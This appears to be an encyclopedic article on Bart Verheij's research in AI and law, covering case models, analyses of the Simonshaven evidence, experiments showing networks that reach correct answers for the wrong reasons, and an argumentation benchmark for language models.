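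*Presumptive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Setting* (Frittella, Kozhemiachenko and Verheij, 2023) extends the formalism to contradictory information. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021), Heng Zheng uses legal precedents as the cases. A groundbreaking decision then adds a case to the model, which can make a previously incoherent argument coherent.

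### The Simonshaven case, with and without numbers

In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, Verheij (2019) applied case models to a complete, real court decision for the first time. He distinguished four hypotheses: Ed was guilty as charged, Perry was the robber, an unknown third person was the robber, or something else had happened. He then went through the evidence as the appeal court had done. The pit was too wet for a long stay, Perry's DNA didn't match, the metal pipe he used in his crimes didn't fit the wounds, and his phone had no link to the location. Each finding made the Perry hypothesis less credible. The last finding against it was that Ed himself had described a bulky white man, which didn't fit Perry. Formally, each finding splits a hypothesis into a case where the finding holds and one where it doesn't, which gave Verheij fourteen cases.

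The sizes of the boxes in Verheij's diagram represent probabilities. Ed's guilt starts at 50%, each of the two robbery hypotheses at 20%, and the remaining possibility at 10%. Given all the evidence, only guilt remains, at 100%.

The Bayesian analyses of the same case reached a different conclusion. In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (2018), Fenton, Neil and colleagues calculated a 74% probability of guilt, well below the 95% they considered necessary for a conviction. Christian Dahlman, who applied Bayes' theorem without a network, also found that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

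Verheij set out to reconstruct the court's reasoning, so his model rules out the possibilities that the court had ruled out. The conviction was therefore built into the model, and doesn't mean that he found the evidence stronger. The model shows which assumptions the court needed but not whether they were right, whereas a Bayesian analysis can contradict the court. One of those assumptions looks awkward, because the model makes guilt the preferred hypothesis before there is any evidence, while in a small example from 2017 Verheij had expressed the presumption of innocence by making innocence the preferred case. He defends preferring guilt by saying that innocence is possible from the beginning and the prosecution has to exclude it, which is a weaker form of the presumption.

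The Bayesian results also have problems. Fenton and Dahlman had to estimate most of their numbers, and Prakken and colleagues remark that Dahlman might well have found sufficient proof if he had set the prior probability of guilt the way Fenton's team did. Meester went further in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* and argued that a Bayesian analysis of a full case isn't feasible. An order is easier to supply than a set of probabilities, but Verheij acknowledged that he had no systematic way of supplying that order. He also noted that attaching numbers has the side effect that ruling out Perry automatically raises the probability of the unknown robber from 20% to 25%, whether or not that makes sense. Frank Zenker, who commented on the analysis, thought the approach promising as a bridge between the two styles but hard to use without training in logic.

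### Tests since 2022

If people have trouble supplying the cases and their order, it may be possible to derive both from data. Bei, Pomerenke and colleagues (2022) tried this at Maastricht University in *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments*. They treated the records in a data set as cases, ranked more frequent combinations higher, and wrote a program that searches for valid arguments. It recovered all the arguments in the legal examples from two of Verheij's papers, along with many correct but irrelevant ones. For instance, if *a* already supports *d*, an argument from *a*, *b* and *c* to *d* is irrelevant unless it restores a conclusion that an exception had blocked.

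The team then used data on house prices in Boston, with 506 records and 14 attributes. The arguments predicted the right price category in 85% of the test records on average, about 4 percentage points better than HeRO, another algorithm that learns arguments. Decision trees reached 100% in some settings. These figures make all the methods look better than they are, because the team first sorted the prices into a few categories. If nearly all the houses fall into one category, a program can score well by always predicting it. Running time was a more serious limitation, since it grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The program has to consider arguments with extra conditions, because a more specific argument may always overrule a general one. The experiment confirmed that Verheij's definitions work on a computer, but larger data sets would need a faster search.

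In Groningen, Ludi van Leeuwen has been testing the Bayesian networks. Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real crime, so in *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios*, van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues simulated crimes on a computer, which gave them a known truth to compare a network with. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks in Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Settings* (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) returns to the missing-suspect problem and evaluates the methods both when the scenarios cover every possibility and when they don't.

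In *Casing the Joint* (August 2026), van Leeuwen and Hampson examined a 51-node network they had built for a real supermarket robbery, using probabilities they had estimated together. They calculated the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, followed the probability of guilt as the evidence came in, and then computed that probability for all 65,536 combinations of 16 pieces of evidence. The last test was reassuring because the probability of guilt always stayed near 0 when fewer than six pieces favoured the prosecution.

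The other tests exposed mistakes. Five likelihood ratios didn't match what the two modellers believed. The evidence about the gun had no effect. One witness had seen a tattoo on the robber's neck, and although the defendant has no such tattoo, this barely lowered the probability of his guilt. The strongest evidence in the network, with a likelihood ratio of 141, came from a witness who recognised the robber as her former partner only after she had heard who the defendant was. Her identification raised the probability of guilt from 0.78 to 0.998. Van Leeuwen and Hampson thought her recollection deserved much less weight. They had agreed on every number in the network, and found the problem only when they looked at what the numbers implied together.

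## Responsible AI: public views and experiments on learning systems

Verheij developed case models to reason about evidence, but he also saw them as a possible basis for AI that learns from examples and can still give reasons. He made this argument in his inaugural lecture of September 2017, published as *Arguments for good artificial intelligence* (Verheij, 2018).

Verheij began with common fears about AI, including the loss of jobs, the loss of privacy, and weapons that decide for themselves when to attack. An advisory committee of the European Union had just called for humans to keep control of machines at all times, and the leaders of more than a hundred companies wanted a ban on "killer robots". His alternative was to build better AI that gives good answers, has good reasons for them and makes good choices.

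Existing systems did only part of this. In a knowledge system, people enter rules and facts that the program reasons with, while a data system learns from examples. Verheij illustrated the weakness of data systems with his own phone. From its location data, Google had correctly inferred that he cycled to work and had taken the train to Amsterdam, but it recorded the 190-kilometre journey home as a bike ride. In a knowledge system, one could add that people don't cycle from Amsterdam to Groningen in two hours. Google's system didn't allow such a correction, and Verheij couldn't get an explanation from it, because its conclusion rested only on the data as a whole.

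Data can also be a poor guide to good choices. When Verheij searched for images using the Dutch word *mens* ("human being"), he got 36 people, four of them women. One of the women was a drawing, and she was the only person who was clearly not white. Knowledge systems can follow a norm that the data don't reflect, but they don't learn from data, are hard to scale up and handle images badly.

Verheij wanted to combine the two in what he called argumentation systems, which "can conduct a critical discussion" by constructing hypotheses and testing them with arguments. He meant case models to link the two, with the cases as the data and the rules that hold in them as the knowledge. For Dutch tort law, he had found sixteen cases, ordered by preference, that make a whole structure of rules and exceptions valid. He thought it was not a big step from such cases to the data that machines learn from,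 but the exponential running time of the 2022 Maastricht experiment suggests that it is bigger than he thought.

### What AI should take from law

Verheij widened the argument in his 2019 presidential address, published as *Artificial intelligence as law* (Verheij, 2020). Many people were then asking for explainable and responsible AI, and he pointed out that researchers in AI and law had worked on this for decades. He said the field needed "to do AI as we do law".

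One of Verheij's examples is a 1967 Dutch Supreme Court decision about a tower with the inscription "The Netherlands disarm". The sign seemed to break a provincial landscape regulation. The court decided that the regulation was not binding because it conflicted with the constitutional freedom of speech. To reach this decision, it had to accept that a sign on a tower counts as speech. There was more than one defensible answer, and the answer could change with society, but the court still had to give one. Verheij had based his argument software on the view that judges build and test a theory of the case, and he wanted AI systems to work the same way. He now called such systems "hybrid critical discussion systems", since some of his audience might find "argumentation" too narrow.

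He also warned against judging a legal AI system by its accuracy alone. According to Dutch statistics, a machine with one button that always returns the verdict "guilty" would be right in 91 out of 100 criminal cases, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how to decide whether somebody is guilty. Real prediction programs had done only modestly better than such simple rules. One predicted US Supreme Court decisions with 70% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the most common outcome of the previous ten years.

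Verheij was also critical of his own field. By combining support with attack, he had arrived at eleven ways to evaluate a set of arguments, almost none of which mattered in practice. He remarked that no lawyer has to ask whether the semi-stable or the stage version applies. He also found it "somewhat discomforting" that IBM's debating system, which could produce reasons for and against a proposal, had come from outside computational argumentation.

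### Learning without explicit rules

IBM's system was an early sign of what became the main objection to Verheij's programme, that learning may supply the reasoning as well, without any need to build it in. Since his lectures, data systems have advanced enormously, mostly without anybody entering rules, and they can now do things he thought required knowledge systems. A chatbot told that nobody cycles 190 kilometres in two hours can take the correction into account, and it can answer questions that begin with "why". Verheij had expected argumentation systems by 2025. Machines could hold a discussion by then, but they had come out of work on data systems.

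In his inaugural lecture, Verheij recalled that people had once wrongly believed in limits to neural networks, and he never claimed that the networks had reached their limit. But he suspected that some impressive answers came from text that humans had already written. To show this, he spent an afternoon on Poor Man's Watson, a script that looks things up with Google and Wikipedia. Given a description of the government's power to take private property for public use, it correctly answers "eminent domain", as IBM's quiz program Watson had done. The script can do this because people have described the concept well on Wikipedia, but small changes in the question or on the internet can make it fail.

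He is less sure that this explains today's language models. In the May 2026 interview with Posthuma, he said it was unclear whether a model that solves a logic puzzle is cleverly reproducing examples or finding the solution itself. He thought that models were now fairly good at giving correct answers, but that reasons and ethical choices remained difficult. The reason a model gives is sometimes correct but often not, and nobody can guarantee its results as they can a calculator's. He therefore considers the technology too unreliable for criminal law.

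Some of his colleagues reply that people make mistakes too. Verheij called this an interesting and rather philosophical question, which hardly answers them. His better answer is that in law the debate leading to a decision matters as much as the outcome. A defendant can challenge a judge's reasons on appeal, but this is only useful if the stated reasons are the ones that decided the case. One can test whether a machine's decisions rest on proper grounds, at least when those grounds are known.

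### Right answers on the wrong grounds

Verheij began such tests with Cor Steging and Lambert Schomaker, a Groningen colleague. Their 2019 paper had the subtitle "systems that perform well for the wrong reasons". Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) give the fullest account in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They use "rationale" to mean the knowledge that can justify a decision, such as the rule that applies.

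They started by repeating an experiment that Trevor Bench-Capon, a British researcher in AI and law, had published in 1993. It uses an invented benefit that pays for visits to a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man;
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be married to the patient;
- not be absent from the United Kingdom;
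- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

Twelve facts about each applicant determine eligibility, and the researchers added 52 irrelevant ones. Because they generated the applicants, they knew the correct rule. They trained small neural networks with one, two or three hidden layers on two kinds of data. In both, half the applicants were eligible. In the "mixed" data, the rejected applicants failed one or more conditions, and in Bench-Capon's version they failed about four on average. In the "single-failure" data, each rejected applicant failed exactly one.

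Steging and colleagues then made test sets in which everybody met all the conditions except possibly one, so that only a network that had learned that condition could do well. One set tested the age condition and another the distance condition. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Test on mixed data | Test on single failures | Age condition | Distance condition |
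|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The problem is clearest in the first row, where a network that classifies 99% of ordinary applicants correctly does no better than chance on distance. On age it does worse than the 57.5% that a program would score by rejecting everybody. It can still do well on the mixed data because applicants who are too young have usually failed several other conditions too. Bench-Capon had already found that four of the six conditions were enough to classify almost 99% of applicants in such data correctly.

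Training on more data helped, but less than choosing the right data. The networks learned the two conditions much better from 2,400 single-failure cases than from 50,000 mixed ones. In a simplified version with only these two conditions and no irrelevant facts, they scored about 98% or more on nearly every test. This suggests that the networks could learn the conditions, but that training on the mixed data did little to make them do so.

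The third domain, Dutch tort law, was real. The researchers expressed the conditions for a duty to pay damages in ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of them had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. When the training set had only 500 cases, about 35% of the possible ones, accuracy on a general test was still 98 to 99%. But these networks had largely missed imputability, the requirement that the person be answerable for the act. According to Steging and colleagues, they wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases where only this requirement failed. The 91 to 94% accuracy they report on the same test implies a lower figure, between half and three-quarters, which is still a high error rate for a legal requirement.

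A likely explanation is that very few cases depend on imputability alone. Any one of three grounds is enough for imputability, so the requirement fails only when all three are absent. Of the 912 cases without a duty to pay, only 16 lack that duty solely because imputability fails. A training set of 500 cases contains 250 of the 912, and so on average only four or five of those 16. A network can ignore them and lose almost no accuracy, but it would then wrongly find the defendant liable in every such case.

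The team used these experiments to develop a method that works with any learning system. Users of the method first check that the system is accurate enough to be worth examining. They then test it on sets that experts design for particular parts of the rationale, and change the training data if it does badly. The method resembles the way programmers test the parts of a program separately, and it needs no access to the inside of the network.

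The method's main limitation is that somebody must already know the correct rule. That was easy with artificial data, but in real case law experts may disagree about the rule, and terms such as "speech" have no fixed boundary. The networks were also tiny, so their scores are not evidence of what current systems can do. The method can still be applied to current systems, where a high score on typical cases can also hide a missing condition. Steging continued this work in his 2024 dissertation, and a 2023 paper with Renooij and Verheij dealt with improving rationales when data are scarce, inconsistent or incomplete.

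### Witnesses who call each other liars

In 2024 the same three researchers turned to language models, presenting *Evaluating Generative Language Models with Argument Attack Chains* at a workshop on AI and access to justice. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) followed it with a larger study, *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*.

The puzzles translate Dung's argumentation frameworks into stories about witnesses. If Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying, we should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, Bob's attack fails and we can believe Alice again. In a single chain, we can believe Alice only when the number of witnesses, including her, is odd. In the harder puzzles, several chains attack Alice's statement at once, and we can believe her only if every attacking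 chain has an even number of witnesses, not counting Alice.

A program generates the puzzles from 474 names and 90 statements, so a model can't have memorised them from the internet, and the researchers can make them as long as they like. They tested seven models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The test set had 2,500 puzzles with single chains of up to 25 witnesses and 2,540 harder ones with several chains and up to 15 witnesses. The researchers also shuffled the sentences of the harder puzzles to see whether the order mattered. Because o1-preview was expensive, they gave it only 75 of the single-chain puzzles and only those harder puzzles that the best of the other models had got wrong.

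The models often failed, even on short puzzles, and their mistakes were inconsistent. o1-preview, which OpenAI had presented as a reasoning model, also made mistakes on the more complex puzzles. GPT-4o-mini solved 54% of the single chains, while always answering "yes" would have scored 52%. In the puzzles with several chains, only about 9% of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always gave the same answer, like Verheij's guilty machine, could have been right 91% of the time by answering "no". Steging and colleagues therefore also used a measure that gives no credit for always returning the same answer.

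The wording may explain part of the failure. The instructions were to believe witnesses "unless there is testimony that they are lying". Taken literally, this means we should stop believing Alice as soon as Bob accuses her, whatever Charlie says about Bob. A model that read the rule this way would solve 52% of the single chains, close to GPT-4o-mini's score. The formal puzzle has only one solution, but the English version is less clear. A fairer test would state that an accusation from a discredited witness doesn't count.

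The test also checks only the answers, not the reasoning behind them, so a model could succeed on an orderly single chain by counting the witnesses. All seven models are now out of date, and the results describe the systems of 2024 and early 2025. The program can produce new and longer puzzles, so it would be easy to repeat the test on current models.

### Policy and risk

On 20 February 2020, Verheij took part in a hearing of the Dutch parliamentary committee on economic affairs and climate about the government's Strategic Action Plan for AI, for which there was also a position paper. That year he also wrote an opinion article for the newspaper *de Volkskrant* with Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist in Delft, and Holger Hoos, an AI researcher then in Leiden. Verheij translates its title as "The Netherlands, take the AI opportunity, now, responsibly!" In September 2024 he joined a panel on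 AI and legal risk at the European Central Bank's legal conference.

Verheij does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic AI risk. He came closest in his inaugural lecture, where he asked whether there would still be a place for humans after the invention of AI superior to them, and answered "Nobody knows". He added that many researchers enjoy discussing this at parties but spend their working days on more specific problems. His slides for a 2019 course describe a robot uprising as speculative (University of Groningen, 2019).

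Verheij has said more about near-term risks. He told Posthuma that social media were meant to make communication easier but had become a means of influencing elections, and that all sorts of things were already going wrong with modern AI. He doesn't expect technology alone to solve these problems, and wants doctors, lawyers and philosophers to help develop AI.

### Hybrid argumentation

Verheij's current theme is hybrid argumentation, in which people and machines reason together. He asks whether machines can contribute to a reasonable discussion, whether people can reason better with machines' help, and whether each can strengthen the other's arguments. Machines have a more active role here than in his argument assistants, which left users to come up with the arguments.

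The theme fits the aims of the Hybrid Intelligence programme. In its 2020 research agenda, Verheij and his co-authors call for AI that extends human intellect and is collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. In 2023 Verheij and Ilaria Tiddi of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam advertised a doctoral position on hybrid argumentation with knowledge graphs, large networks of facts that a computer can search.

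Chatbots have made the subject more urgent. According to the abstract of a keynote lecture, *Augmenting human and machine argumentation*, chatbots readily discuss any reasonable topic but can make "weird mistakes". The abstract raises the question of what argumentation theory, which has dealt with human discussion since antiquity, can do to make machine argumentation more reasonable.

At a birthday party, a lawyer told Verheij that he often put questions about employment law to Google's AI model first and then checked the answers, and wondered whether this was making him stupid. Verheij told Posthuma that it need not, as long as people remain critical. He said some skills will disappear, as mental arithmetic did with the calculator, but he thinks a good discussion requires people to listen carefully and keep their independence, even when they are talking to a machine. Since 2024 he has been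 working with Joëlle Swart and Marcel Broersma, from Groningen's journalism department, on a doctoral project about how people can judge the reliability of news and online information in the age of generative AI.

From 31 March to 4 April 2025, Verheij held a workshop on hybrid argumentation and responsible AI at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, which he organised with Khalid Al Khatib, Serena Villata, Jodi Schneider and Jan Albert van Laar. That year he also discussed the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in a webinar of the Jantina Tammes School with Schomaker, Tommaso Caselli and Dirk Pleiter. The announcement called the response to DeepSeek "irrational", and the speakers also considered opportunities for Europe.
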